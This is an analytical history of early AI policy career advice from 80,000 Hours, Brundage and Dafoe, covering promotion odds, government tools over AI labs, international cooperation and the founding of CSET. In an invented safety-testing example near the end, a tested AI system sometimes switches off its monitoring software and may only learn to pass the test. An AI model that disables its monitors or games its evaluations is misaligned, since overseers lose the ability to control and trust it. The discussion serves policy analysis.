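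80,000 Hours also thought government posts were less competitive than equally influential jobs in industry. It compared them with "earning to give", taking a well-paid job to donate the money. It reasoned that almost everyone wants a higher salary but fewer people want to influence a public budget, so a talented person should be able to direct more dollars from inside government. That seems plausible for the middle ranks, but less convincing for the posts 80,000 Hours most wanted readers to reach, because its article described the shortcut to them, from a university or think tank into a political appointment, as extremely competitive.

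### The odds of reaching the top

The two targets were the roughly 4,000 political appointments and the roughly 7,000 posts in the Senior Executive Service (SES), the top grade of the career civil service. Political appointees usually have more influence but leave when the administration changes, if not before. Having served one party can also make it harder to work for the other.

According to a "very simplistic model" in the article, a federal employee in Washington can expect to spend 6% of a career in the SES. That figure is an average over everyone, including the large majority who never enter it. It is the product of two numbers:

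expected share of career in the SES = chance of ever entering × share of a career that entrants spend there

Nobody spends a whole career in the SES, so the chance of entering must be above 6%. It is 12% if entrants spend half their careers there, and 24% if they spend a quarter.

The reasoning is correct, but the 6% is hard to explain. The article's footnotes do not derive it, and its headcounts give a much lower figure. The 7,000 SES posts are 1.9% of the 370,000 federal employees in Washington, and adding political appointees raises the share only to about 3%. For the SES alone to make up 6%, the pool would have to be about 117,000 people, less than a third of the number given. The pool might have been limited to professional staff, but the article does not mention this.

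The model also assumes that only Washington employees are promoted to the SES. But only about 7 in 10 career members worked in the Washington area between 1998 and 2022, according to the Partnership for Public Service, a non-profit that studies the federal workforce. Counting only the Washington posts would lower the share to about 1.3%.

Correcting the figure weakens the conclusion less than one might expect. With an average share of 1.9%, the chance of ever entering the SES is still above 6% as long as entrants spend less than about a third of their careers there. Someone who worked for 35 years and spent the last ten in the SES would meet that condition. A typical Washington employee might therefore have a 6 or 7% chance, which is close to the article's minimum but far below the 12 or 24% that its own average would suggest.

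80,000 Hours expected its readers to do better than typical employees. It had not collected data on this, and relied on a common belief in Washington that Yale and Harvard law graduates rise faster. It also cited its earlier estimate that graduates of those schools had a 1 in 8 to 1 in 12 chance of getting into Congress if they tried, against perhaps 1 in 40 for congressional staffers. This supports the idea that some credentials help in politics, but running for Congress is different from seeking promotion in an agency. Some of its interviewees expected ambitious people to move up much faster than usual, while others thought promotion took longer in government than in industry because government was less meritocratic.

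The odds have changed since then. The Partnership for Public Service's *The politicization of federal leadership* reports that the career SES shrank by 30% in the first year of Donald Trump's second term, while the number of political appointees who do not need Senate approval rose unusually fast. Unless the workforce below the SES shrank as much, an official's chance of reaching the top by the career route fell. There are now more political posts, but they suit only people whose party is in power.

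### Twenty officials from two hundred recruits

The 2019 summary did not explain the "hundreds" of people for whom there was room. The current text explains it in two steps. At least 20 senior offices would probably have some part in AI policy, so it would be valuable to have at least 20 senior people who understood advanced AI. If a typical entrant has about a 10% chance of reaching a senior role, then about 200 people need to start:

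20 ÷ 0.10 = 200

The result is an average, so if each person's chance is independent, 200 entrants have only slightly better than even odds of producing 20 or more senior officials. A 90% chance would require about 260 entrants.

A larger problem is that the calculation counts everyone who reaches a senior role at any point in their life, but they can influence an important decision only if they are in office when it comes up. The 6% figure is more useful here because it measures the average share of a career spent in the SES. At that rate, if 200 entrants were spread evenly over all career stages, about 12 would be in the SES at any one time. At the 1.9% rate implied by the headcounts, there would be about four, and having 20 in place at once would take more than 1,000 entrants. Fewer would be needed if some readers had better prospects or became political appointees, but 200 still looks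 too low for a plan that depends on having people in office at the right time.

The calculation also depends on the 20 people being in the right offices. 80,000 Hours listed about 15 congressional committees and more than 20 agencies and offices that might matter, so 20 people promoted for ordinary reasons would leave many of those places without any of them. 80,000 Hours acknowledged that each new recruit would add less than the last, but thought the field was a long way from having too many.

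### Dividing the budget by the officials

To show how much a senior official might influence, the article divides the federal discretionary budget, the part that Congress sets each year, by the number of people at each level. It gives the budget as $1.2 trillion, but its table matches the $1.7 trillion that a footnote gives for 2022, apart from some rounding in the first row. 80,000 Hours apparently updated the table in 2023 without changing the total in the sentence above it.

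| Group | People | Each person's share of $1.2 trillion | Each person's share of $1.7 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal employees, except postal workers | 2.3 million | $520,000 | $740,000 |
| Federal employees in Washington | 370,000 | $3.2m | $4.6m |
| SES and political appointees | 12,000 | $100m | $142m |
| Political appointees | 4,000 | $300m | $425m |

So the original readers probably saw a figure of about $300 million a year for each political appointee. Whichever total one uses, the table divides the same money four times, once for each group, so it counts the same dollar for an appointee, for the SES member who reports to them and for that member's staff. 80,000 Hours pointed out this double counting and called the method a rough upper bound on average influence. It guessed that the method greatly overstated the influence of junior people and understated that of senior people.

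The averages show that the government spends a great deal for each senior official, so a small improvement in one official's decisions could be worth a lot. A member of the SES who could move 1% of $142 million to a better use would redirect $1.4 million a year, far more than almost anyone could donate from a salary. But the table is no evidence that an official could move 1%. Congress has already decided what most of the money is for, and superiors limit what an official can do with the rest.

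The averages also don't separate spending on AI from other spending. The Defense Department accounts for over $800 billion of the $1.7 trillion. Its 2024 request for science and technology research and development, which included AI among many other subjects, was $17.8 billion, or about 1% of the total. The article's example of programme managers at the government's advanced research agencies for defence and intelligence is a better guide. These managers are often responsible for more than $10 million a year of research on new technology. That is a small fraction of the average political appointee's share, but a manager has a real say in how to spend it.

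Besides, the most valuable things an official could do about AI might cost almost nothing. 80,000 Hours gave the example of negotiating an agreement to avoid a race to the bottom on safety. An official with no budget could matter enormously by helping to reach one, while someone managing $425 million for roads or hospitals might never affect AI.

### What has to go right

Despite these large numbers, 80,000 Hours thought the median person in AI policy would have little social impact. The 2019 original may not have put this so strongly, but the forum post already called the career "high-risk, high-reward".

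Several conditions must all hold for someone to have a large impact. The person must be in the right place at the right time, and have the judgement and expertise to know what to do there. AI must have major benefits or dangers. Getting countries and companies to cooperate must be possible, but not so easy that others would manage it anyway. And early decisions must be able to have lasting effects, through critical junctures or in some other way.

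A critical juncture is a moment when a decision sets a course that is hard to reverse later. In a footnote, Garfinkel suggested four ways that AI might bring one about:

- tensions over AI could contribute to a war that does irreversible harm;
- countries might have one brief opportunity to set up a better-coordinated international order;
- AI could make a political system permanent, perhaps a totalitarian one;
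- one country or company could win the race to advanced AI and gain unusual influence over later choices, such as how to handle other dangerous technologies.

None of these has to happen. AI might spread gradually, with many chances to correct mistakes. The industrial revolution gave some Western countries an advantage that lasted a couple of centuries and is now wearing away, so even a huge technological change may not determine the long-term future. Even if the industrial revolution was a critical juncture, a clever and well-meaning person living through it would have struggled to know how to improve its long-term effects.

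International cooperation has a mixed record. Countries have discussed limiting carbon emissions for around three decades, but global emissions have kept rising. The Montreal Protocol, which took effect in 1989, led to large cuts in the gases that damage the ozone layer, but replacing those gases was much cheaper than cutting carbon emissions. Cooperation on advanced AI might be easier than on climate if only a few countries and companies can build it, but harder if being ahead is very valuable.

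80,000 Hours thought critical junctures were most plausible if AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work arrived suddenly or unexpectedly. It suggested that readers might therefore concentrate on sudden scenarios, where they could do the most good. This makes the first condition harder to meet, because an official can take decades to reach a senior post and would have no warning of when a sudden development will come.

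Brundage was already moving away from that picture. In the podcast with Clark, he told 80,000 Hours that the distinction between short-term and long-term AI policy was "super overblown", and accepted some blame for spreading it in his own guide. He saw growing evidence that AI would advance gradually. If he was right, there might be fewer decisive moments, which would limit how much any one official could achieve. But an official could learn from early problems and work with the same companies and policy tools later, which would make a useful career more likely.

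### Does the expected value justify the career?

The article recommended the career because of its expected value, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A small chance of a very large benefit can outweigh a large chance of achieving nothing. The median outcome does not depend on the size of that rare benefit, so one can consistently expect little from most entrants and still want hundreds of them.

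An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose an entrant has a 10% chance of reaching a senior role, as in the headcount estimate, a 1 in 10 chance that the role is the right one at the right time, a 1 in 5 chance that a critical juncture occurs, and a 1 in 10 chance of then changing the outcome for the better. Multiplying these gives a 1 in 5,000 chance of success. If success would lower the chance of a global catastrophe by one percentage point, 200 entrants would together lower it by an average of 0.04 percentage points. That is within the 0.01 to 0.1 points that Wiblin's 2017 estimates implied for doubling the world's spending on AI safety, which looked like an excellent bargain. But there would be about a 96% chance that none of the 200 changed the outcome for the better.

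Nobody had measured most of these probabilities. Halving all four would cut the benefit to a sixteenth, or 0.0025 points, and doubling them would multiply it by 16. Reasonable people could easily differ by that much on each one, so the calculation can support enthusiasm or indifference, depending on whose estimates it uses.

The last probability is the most doubtful, because an official can also make things worse. If an entrant is as likely to harm a decision as to improve it, and the harms are as large as the benefits, the expected value is zero however senior they become. 80,000 Hours conceded that it is often hard to tell whether an action in government does more good than harm, and that some kinds of government involvement could intensify the race it wanted to prevent. It also did not know how much better decisions someone concerned about the long-term effects of AI would make than a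 typical talented official. That difference matters more than the size of any budget, since another capable person would usually have filled the post. The article's best answer was that very few officials were thinking about catastrophic risks from advanced AI, so a newcomer who was might notice a danger that colleagues would miss.

80,000 Hours could not expect its records to show soon whether AI policy was a valuable path. It measured its success by counting the people who changed careers because of its advice and rating each change by its expected impact. According to its *Annual Review* for 2018, a successful move into a priority path such as AI policy generally earned at least 10 points if 80,000 Hours' advice had played an important role. These ratings were based on the belief that the path was valuable, so recruiting more people would raise the total even if that belief was wrong.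 80,000 Hours could lower a rating later if someone did not follow through, but it might take decades to find out whether a person had influenced a critical juncture.

An organisation that advises hundreds of people can accept that nearly all of them will achieve little if one might do something extraordinary, but each of those people has only one career. 80,000 Hours told readers that the path might be a bad fit if knowing they would probably have little impact would demotivate them. It also warned that salaries were well below those in business and that people who wanted to advance quickly might work up to 80 hours a week.

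People who took the advice could still do useful work if they never dealt with advanced AI. They might help to prevent a pandemic or a war between great powers, or leave with management and policy skills that other employers want. This fallback makes the choice much safer, and it doesn't depend on guesses about critical junctures. But it best suits people who would be content with a government career even if AI policy never became important, and offers much less to a reader who cares only about AI.

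## What power were governments expected to have over large AI labs?

A job in government can reduce AI risk only if governments can change what AI developers do. When 80,000 Hours published its article on US policy careers in January 2019, private labs did most of the leading AI research. The extract kept by Giving Compass names DeepMind and OpenAI among them. An official could affect these labs only through the government's use of law, money, contracts, trade controls or pressure.

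Neither 80,000 Hours nor Brundage fully explained how a policy job would lead to a change inside a lab. Allan Dafoe, who by then directed GovAI, came closest in *AI Governance* (2018), a research agenda of about 50 pages on the technology, its politics and the institutions that might manage it. He thought that building the right institutions was plausibly close to both necessary and sufficient for dealing with the extreme risks. But on whether and how states would take control of AI companies, he mostly listed questions for others to answer. Five months later, 80,000 Hours told readers that the US government would probably be a key actor.

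80,000 Hours may have added some of its more detailed reasons in the 2023 revision, so Dafoe's work is better evidence of what people expected at the time.

### Governments would step in

80,000 Hours reasoned that governments usually get involved in developing or controlling technologies that change society quickly. AI was likely to spread through transport, health care, education and manufacturing. It might also cause mass unemployment or extreme inequality, which politicians would find hard to ignore.

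Dafoe expected public opinion to help push governments to act on AI, as it had helped bring about bans on nuclear energy and genetically modified organisms. His main example was Sputnik, the satellite the Soviet Union launched in 1957. American intelligence agencies already knew how far the Soviet programme had got, and the Eisenhower administration tried to persuade the public that the launch was not very important. But within months the United States had reorganised its technology policy and set up the research agency now known as DARPA. A comparable shock from AI could lead to new rules for labs that had faced hardly any.

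The expectation assumes that the shock comes in time. Dafoe described a common view that companies will have good reasons to build safe systems after a few accidents lead to lawsuits, consumer pressure or regulation. He pointed out that this works only if recoverable accidents happen before an unrecoverable one. The view therefore offers little reassurance to someone who fears a sudden loss of control.

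It also leaves open what governments would do after stepping in. Dafoe worried about hasty regulation, but a frightened government could just as easily pay its companies to develop AI faster. Still, the Sputnik example is a good reason to have informed people in office beforehand, because politicians who must act within months have to use ideas that already exist.

### Armed forces would want advanced AI

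According to 80,000 Hours, the United States had remained a superpower for half a century largely by having better technology than its adversaries, and was now looking to AI to keep that advantage. Brundage expected security officials to pay more attention to AI.

Dafoe wrote that if a state came to see general AI as a critical military or economic asset, it might try to "control, close, and securitize" research. Closing research means stopping people from sharing it, and securitising it means treating it as a matter of national security. In 2018 most basic AI research was open, partly because scientists wanted recognition for their results. A government could restrict publication or put a lab under supervision, and the lab would then have to satisfy defence officials as well as its owners.

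This would give the state power over the lab without necessarily making the lab safer. Dafoe saw one possible benefit, which was that a leader that keeps its methods secret may hold a big enough lead to be careful. That would help if close races are the most dangerous, but he was not sure they are. Secrecy would also make it harder for other countries to check that the leader was being careful.

Talk of AI's military advantages could itself encourage an arms race. In an interview, *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Dafoe explained the context of Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. Putin was speaking to Russian students at a televised event about their science projects. He also said that Russia would share its AI with others, but the press mostly reported the remark about ruling the world. Dafoe worried that a country could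 start racing merely because it believed its rival was. Brundage likewise warned readers that promoting AI as a source of strategic advantage without saying enough about cooperation could make an arms race more likely. This was awkward for newcomers to defence policy, because telling generals that advanced AI will win wars is the quickest way to interest them in it.

The military would also need the labs' help. 80,000 Hours acknowledged that the leading labs had far more technical expertise than the US armed forces, which gives the labs bargaining power.

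### States had tools that no lab could match

80,000 Hours compared the US federal budget, about $6.4 trillion a year in the current version of its article, with the combined annual revenue of the world's 19 largest companies. But only the part of that budget that reaches a lab affects it, so the government's other powers matter too. The table below lists the tools that 80,000 Hours named in different parts of the article. It did not explain how each would work on a lab, so the second and third columns give the most direct way to use each tool and the main weakness of doing so.

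| Tool | How it could change what a lab does | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes and tax breaks | Makes safety work cheaper or risky work dearer | Officials can tell the two apart |
| Regulation | Requires tests or forbids some uses | Someone can define and check the conduct |
| Antitrust action | Blocks a merger or breaks up a company | More competition does not mean less caution |
| Priority for government contracts | Puts the state's orders ahead of other customers' | The lab sells something the state needs |
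| Research funding | Pays for safety work that companies neglect | Labs use the results |
| Visa restrictions | Limits which foreign researchers a lab can hire | Those researchers do not simply join a rival abroad |
| Controls on foreign investment | Keeps foreign owners away from a lab's knowledge | The knowledge does not leave by another route |

Governments can use regulation and research funding to target safety directly. But 80,000 Hours discussed visas and investment controls in terms of their effect on the race between developers. These policies help determine who is ahead, but a lab with fewer foreign investors has no particular reason to test its systems more carefully.

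The tools can also conflict. For example, breaking up a large company would create more developers, which is a problem for any plan that relies on a small group agreeing to be careful.

Dafoe also warned that companies might move, or threaten to, if one country taxed them heavily, and that governments might then compete to offer the lightest burden. He did not know how firmly AI businesses were tied to a place. He added that companies can deceive regulators who are as clever as their managers, as Volkswagen did over its cars' emissions, and he feared that powerful AI systems might be much more intelligent than the institutions governing them.

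80,000 Hours did not think the US government was using most of this power yet. It preferred policy jobs at top labs partly because it expected the labs to matter more to AI's development in the immediate future. The government's tools were a reason to expect it to have influence later.

### States could start a race to the bottom or prevent one

If a government requires rival labs to do the same safety tests, no lab falls behind the others by being careful. This is the advice's clearest explanation of how a government could make a lab safer, and it applies even to labs whose leaders already want to be cautious.

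How much a government would have to do depends on what safety costs. Dafoe sorted opinions on this into rough groups, measuring the cost of making a system safe against the cost of developing it:

- If safety is easy, modest effort is enough, perhaps 1 to 10% of the development cost.
- If it is of medium difficulty, it adds perhaps 10 to 100%.
- If it is hard or nearly impossible, it costs more than the system itself, and perhaps far more.

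If safety work added 5% to the cost or time of developing a system, many companies would do it to protect their reputations, and a rule requiring it would mainly catch the careless ones. At 50%, a company that skipped the work could undercut its rivals or release its system much sooner, so the rule would need real penalties. At 200%, developers would have strong reasons to fight the rule or move somewhere it didn't apply. Dafoe thought a steep trade-off between safety and performance might call for extreme solutions.

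This expectation depends on governments caring more about safety than about winning, which they might not. In his interview with Wiblin and Harris, Dafoe described a possible return to economic nationalism, in which each country builds up its own AI champion, as countries once did with cars, oil and commercial aircraft. A government with a champion to protect has a reason to be lenient with it, which is one way states could make a race worse.

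A national rule also covers only the labs in that country's jurisdiction. A US law can slow the two closest competitors equally if both are American, but if one is Chinese, the law could slow only the American lab, and opponents would certainly use that as an argument against it.

### A few developers would be easier to coordinate

80,000 Hours argued that agreements generally get harder to reach as the number of parties grows, so advanced AI might be easier to manage if only a few actors could build it. Five developers form ten pairs that must trust each other, while 50 form 1,225. A government could also monitor five developers with a small staff of inspectors.

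Dafoe thought AI might be a natural global oligopoly, an industry in which a few firms take most of the market, because AI services cost a lot to develop and very little to supply to one more customer. A company with many users also collects more data, which improves its product and attracts more users. The number of leading developers has stayed small so far. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) covers five of the largest frontier developers.

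Dafoe, however, listed oligopoly among the dangers of AI because it would concentrate wealth and encourage countries to fight over the winning companies. Both views can be right. A handful of very large companies are easy to find, and they can reach an agreement more easily because they can all send someone to the same meeting. But each has more lawyers, more money and more importance to its country's economy than a small company would, which may make it harder for a government to force them to agree.

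An inspector would also need to know what to look for inside each company. In the interview by Wiblin and Harris, Dafoe compared AI with nuclear power. The Acheson–Lilienthal report, written by American officials after the Second World War, identified the steps in nuclear production that were dangerous in themselves, so an international agency would have known which sites to control. Dafoe saw no similar division between safe and dangerous work in AI, because a powerful system built for a harmless task can often do a dangerous one.

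### Did the rising cost of computing drive the advice?

The career guides base their arguments mostly on the state's general powers, its military interests, the danger of an AI race and the shortage of officials who understood AI. They contain very little about computing.

The omission is surprising in hindsight, because computing hardware is a partial answer to the question of what to inspect. Training the most capable systems takes many specialised chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that governments can use this reliance on chips, since they are physical and their supply chain is extremely concentrated. It credits one earlier author as among the first to make this point, though in less detail.

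Some of the evidence was public in May 2018. *AI and compute* (Amodei and Hernandez, 2018), an analysis for OpenAI, found that the computation used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, a total increase of more than 300,000-fold. Doubling every two years, the traditional pace of progress in computer chips, would have produced a sevenfold increase.

A short calculation shows what this implied for costs. At that rate, the largest run uses about 11.5 times as much computation each year. Dafoe cited an AI Impacts estimate that the amount of computing a dollar buys was doubling only every three to five years, which is a gain of 15 to 26% a year. Dividing one by the other, the price of the largest run would rise nine- or tenfold annually:

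11.5 ÷ 1.26 ≈ 9, and 11.5 ÷ 1.15 = 10

Within three years, the cost of a training run would rise from $1 million to between $770 million and $1 billion. Very few organisations could pay that, and a government could easily find the ones that did.

People who discussed OpenAI's finding at the time were mostly interested in other questions. Dafoe cited it in a section on measuring and forecasting AI progress. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, asked what would happen if experiments kept growing so fast. A forum post, *On AI and Compute*, replied to Ben Garfinkel, who expected the trend to stop soon. He also thought that if AI had needed that much more computing to reach its current abilities, its algorithms must be worse than people had supposed. His doubt about the trend was reasonable, given how quickly costs would have risen. *Transformative AI and Compute* gave a later estimate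 of 6.2 months for the doubling time. At that rate, the price of the largest run would still roughly triple each year, on the same assumptions about hardware.

Wiblin and Harris published their interview with Dafoe two days after OpenAI's analysis, though they had recorded it earlier. Dafoe gave computing as a reason AI might arrive suddenly. Training a system then took one million to 100 million times as much computation as running it, so whoever trained the first general AI might be able to run ten million copies on the same machines. This gave governments a reason to worry about AI, but not a way to control the labs building it.

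A few passages did connect computing with governable firms:

- Brundage's remarks to Wiblin on concentrated computing power, and his idea of trading access to it for safety monitoring, came a year before OpenAI's analysis.
- Dafoe asked in one sentence how a state might close off AI research "or assets (like compute)", but did not pursue it.
- 80,000 Hours noted that if training costs kept rising, only the best-resourced governments and companies might be able to afford the largest systems. This is a footnote to its argument about having few developers, and it could date from either 2019 or 2023.

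Some people had the idea that chips would give officials a way to control labs, but none of these passages gives it as a reason to take a government job. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the hardware cost of the leading AI supercomputers had doubled every year and that companies owned most of the machines.

### An invented example: a safety-testing rule

This example is made up, including the figures. Congress has told the US Commerce Department to require safety tests for advanced AI, and a lab has just spent $100 million developing a new system.

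1. A department lawyer drafts a rule that developers must test "advanced AI" before releasing it. An official who knows the technology points out that the phrase could cover a spam filter, and that a dangerous system might do harm while the lab is still using it privately. The next draft defines the systems by what they can do and covers use inside the lab.
2. Other departments comment. The Defense Department wants an exemption for military systems. The official agrees to one, but words it so that a lab cannot exempt a commercial product by selling a copy to the army.
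3. The lab offers to run its own tests and report whether the system passed. The official knows that a system can behave well in tests and badly elsewhere, and asks for outside testers who see the full results.
4. The final rule takes effect. The tests cost the lab $5 million, and a two-month delay costs it $20 million in sales, so complying costs $25 million.
5. The lab's managers consider skipping the tests. A fine deters them, if they care only about money, when the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught is more than $25 million. With a one in ten chance of being caught, the fine must exceed $250 million. If better inspections raise the chance to one in two, a fine of just over $50 million is enough.
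6. The lab complies, and the testers find that the system sometimes switches off the software that monitors it. The lab retrains it. Someone in government must now judge whether the fault has gone or the system has only learned to pass that test.

The official did not need to be very senior for most of this. Mid-level officials routinely change definitions and the wording of exemptions, and a badly worded rule could have let the lab comply without changing anything. This supports the advisers' belief that knowledge of AI was useful in government. The last step is harder because it depends on technical methods that may not exist.

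The example also begins after Congress has been persuaded to act, which is the most difficult part. A court could later strike the rule down, or a new president could withdraw it. Safety in the example costs a quarter of what the lab spent on development, which puts it in Dafoe's medium category. If it had cost $200 million, the lab might have abandoned the system or tried to build it in another country.

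### Could states agree with one another?

National rules don't restrict foreign developers, so the advisers had to consider whether governments could cooperate. 80,000 Hours drew a relevant contrast between the Montreal Protocol on ozone and the climate agreements. Despite the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement, only a handful of countries had legally binding goals to reduce carbon emissions.

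80,000 Hours pointed to what people had to give up under each agreement to explain the difference. The ozone-damaging gases were cheaper to replace and came from industries that made up a smaller part of the world economy, whereas nearly everyone in every country emits carbon dioxide. The number of countries does not explain the difference, because almost every country took part in both efforts through the United Nations.

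AI resembles the ozone case in having few producers. But restricting it would require a sacrifice that looks more like cutting carbon emissions, especially if Dafoe was right that AI would be like a new electricity and transform every part of the economy. The ozone comparison is therefore less encouraging than the small number of developers suggests. It offers the most hope for agreements that require little of countries, such as shared safety tests, and the least for an agreement to stop developing AI.

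80,000 Hours suggested that countries might still find it easier to cooperate on AI than on climate change, because the harm from failing to cooperate might come sooner or the worst outcomes might be even worse. It conceded that the first reason depends on countries getting good warning. Its condition that cooperation be possible but not too easy helps someone choose a career only if they can tell how difficult cooperation will be.

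Dafoe tried to be more specific. He guessed that countries would be more likely to cooperate on AI under six conditions:

| Condition | His view of AI in 2018 |
|---|---|
| Both sides see a strong interest in agreeing | Could be favourable, if they come to see the risk of catastrophe and the benefits of cooperating |
| They trust each other in other matters | Fairly favourable between China and the West, compared with earlier arms races |
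| They agree on what complying means | Unfavourable |
| Each can check quickly and easily that the other complies | Unfavourable, though new technical methods might help |
| Neither loses much if the other cheats | Unfavourable, though new technical methods might help |
| Neither gains much by cheating | Unfavourable |

Four of the six were against cooperation. Ben Buchanan, a security scholar who commented on the 80,000 Hours article, added that a country has to convince its rival that it is not racing, and that countries have often misread each other. Foreigners cannot normally inspect the computers an AI lab uses, so even an honest promise not to race would be hard to prove.

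Dafoe described four kinds of international body that might help. The mildest would only set safety standards, and he thought it almost certainly feasible and worth pursuing. A stronger one would also decide who had broken the rules and authorise other countries to punish them, as the World Trade Organization does. A third could enforce the rules itself. The strongest would have a monopoly on developing the dangerous technology, as American officials proposed for atomic energy in 1946.

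That proposal, the Baruch Plan, failed. In the interview by Wiblin and Harris, Dafoe largely blamed Stalin and the Soviet Union, and did not think the failure was a fair test of whether countries could ever jointly control a dangerous technology. He also quoted Demis Hassabis, one of DeepMind's founders, who wanted work on coordination to start early so that developers would not cut corners on safety near the end. Hassabis expected coordination to be "a hard problem when you're talking about national governments". The career advisers were asking people to spend decades inside those governments, and their best hope for an agreement between the main rivals depended partly on relations between China and the West in 2018.

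## Who went to Washington, and how did its largest new institution begin?

In January 2019, Open Philanthropy awarded $55 million to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington that would advise officials on AI and national security. That same month, 80,000 Hours urged Americans to seek jobs in the federal government. Until then, people worried about advanced AI had found only a few ways into Washington, and most of these led to jobs on other subjects.

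### Ways in before CSET

Scientists had the clearest route into government, through the American Association for the Advancement of Science fellowships that Brundage had recommended in 2017. TechCongress placed people with technology backgrounds in congressional offices. In *Helen Toner on the new 30-person research group in DC* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), Toner, CSET's director of strategy, advised other newcomers to enrol in graduate school and look for summer internships, which might consist of going to events and taking notes. Few jobs dealt specifically with AI and security, so she suggested that people might specialise in a neighbouring field with more jobs, such as cybersecurity, and learn enough about machine learning to be strong candidates when the right job came up.

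Vacancies were increasing by the time of that interview, in July 2019, when 80,000 Hours' job board listed 70 in AI strategy and governance, in Washington and elsewhere. Two years earlier, Brundage's list of places doing serious long-term work included eight employers.

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds new technology for the intelligence agencies, had closer ties to the people in this history than any other government research agency. Jason Matheny, who became its director, had been a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2009 and 2010. When he visited Oxford again, the institute reported that it had been advising IARPA for some time on existential risk, meaning dangers that could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. This gave Oxford researchers a way to reach American officials, but it created few jobs.

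Paul Scharre led a programme on technology and national security at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In August 2017, Open Philanthropy gave CNAS $260,000 so that Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, could finish a manuscript on the risks of advanced technology, host a workshop and give about four speeches. Toner, who then worked for Open Philanthropy, assessed the grant. A year later, Open Philanthropy added $400,352 so that Danzig could keep presenting his ideas to American officials and take them to security leaders abroad.

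CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018) was the result. For its launch, CNAS assembled speakers including a retired vice chair of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, a programme manager from IARPA and an office director from DARPA. The foundation had thus spent about $660,000 to help one well-connected man put his case to the people it most wanted to reach.

### Danzig's argument about superiority

American forces try to have better technology than any possible enemy, partly to deter attacks. Danzig accepted the aim but argued that superiority is not the same as security. Deterrence works by influencing people who are deciding whether to attack, so it doesn't prevent accidents.

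He expected new technologies to cause many accidents, because the technologies are complex, hard to understand and constantly interacting with one another. He also expected sabotage and what he called emergent effects, which come from a whole system rather than any single part. He gave the First World War as an example of an emergent effect, which he thought arose from the way countries had adapted to new technology.

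On this view, being ahead can make accidents more likely. Other countries usually copy advances quickly, and they may have lower safety standards and spend less on meeting them. Each American success therefore tends to spread dangerous systems, which then interact with American ones. Danzig thought nobody could reliably estimate the resulting risk or stop it from growing. He saw little and declining benefit in the usual remedy of keeping a human involved in each operation.

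He wanted the armed forces to shift some of their effort from preparing for attacks to preparing for accidents. He also wanted them to build safeguards into technologies during design, because insecure computer systems had shown how expensive it is to add them once everyone depends on the technology. And he thought they should work with their opponents on accident reporting, shared controls, contingency plans and treaties, since an AI system or a pathogen that escapes in one country can do harm in another.

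The argument suited its audience because a general could accept all of it without believing in superintelligence, and because it drew on nuclear weapons and aviation, which the armed forces already knew well. Danzig admitted that the advice about opponents was the hardest to follow. The military would have to cooperate on safety with the countries it was trying to outdo, which Dafoe also expected to be difficult.

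### Why Open Philanthropy paid for a think tank

Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* gives the foundation's reasons for funding the center. The foundation expected that if AI kept advancing quickly, people would demand government action more and more often. The government might respond with large funding decisions or regulation, either of which could greatly change the benefits and risks of AI, depending on details that nobody could foresee in 2019. Open Philanthropy therefore thought it valuable to make sure officials had good advisers by the time they had to decide.

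The foundation shared Danzig's view that defence and foreign policy officials often cared too much about superiority. Some of the AI risks it considered most important were accidents or emergent effects, including arms races and "use it or lose it" first strikes, in which a country attacks because it fears losing its weapons if it waits. It thought a single-minded pursuit of superiority could make these risks much worse. In a footnote, the foundation disclosed that it had funded Danzig's outreach. He had drafted the manuscript before the first grant, so the foundation had not paid him to reach his conclusions, but his report was not independent support for the foundation's case either.

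This reasoning partly avoids a weakness in Flynn's plan, which relied on individuals to wait in influential posts for the research. An institution can wait more easily than a person because it keeps its contacts and reputation when staff leave, and it can hire different experts as the questions change. It can also do useful work on other matters while it waits.

The grant was very large for the field, averaging $11 million a year. AI Impacts had expected the whole world to spend less than that in 2017 on reducing the risk from superintelligent machines. This comparison exaggerates the grant's relative size, because the forecast left out near-term policy, which was to take up most of CSET's time. Georgetown University announced the centre under the title *Largest US Center on Artificial Intelligence and Policy Comes to Georgetown*, and Wiblin called the award Open Philanthropy's largest to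 date. The foundation described the grant as an "excellent bet" within its "hits-based" approach, in which it accepts that many grants will fail if a few succeed on a grand scale.

Luke Muehlhauser, who investigated the grant, had changed direction. In 2013, as MIRI's director, he was turning from strategy to technical research. Six years later, he announced the foundation's support for CSET in *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank* (Muehlhauser, 2019).

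### The foundation's doubts

Open Philanthropy published its reservations about the grant along with its reasons for making it. It said that useful advice about new technology is difficult to give, and that the grant might be premature because people understood the benefits and risks of advanced AI so poorly. That was a fair worry, since Muehlhauser himself still found little agreement about goals in his 2021 essay on longtermist AI governance.

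The foundation also feared that heavy government involvement in AI, especially regulation, might do harm if it came too soon. CSET could bring this about by drawing attention to AI as a security matter. Karnofsky had been wary of regulation for similar reasons in 2016. But the foundation believed that CSET shared its caution and could communicate carefully.

It did not list the danger, which Brundage and Dafoe had both raised, that talk of AI as a source of military advantage can itself encourage an arms race. The omission is strange because Open Philanthropy named arms races among the risks it wanted to reduce and was paying for a think tank whose staff would regularly discuss AI and China with security officials.

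Toner did try to discourage that way of thinking when she testified in June 2019 to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. She wanted its members to stop thinking of AI as something like a rocket, which the United States could keep inside its borders, because AI had so many uses and researchers shared almost all their findings freely. She told Wiblin and Harris that a good test of any statement about AI is to replace "AI" with "advanced statistics" and see if it still makes sense. She feared that if the government restricted publication without researchers' support, some would move abroad and American research would slow down.

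### The founding team

Open Philanthropy introduced eight of the founders, of whom five had held government posts:

| Founder | Role at CSET | Earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | Founding director | Director of IARPA; earlier, existential risk research at FHI and work in global health |
| Dewey Murdick | Director of data science | Deputy chief scientist at the Department of Homeland Security; programme manager at IARPA; the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative |
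| William Hannas | Lead analyst | Senior CIA analyst of Chinese science and technology |
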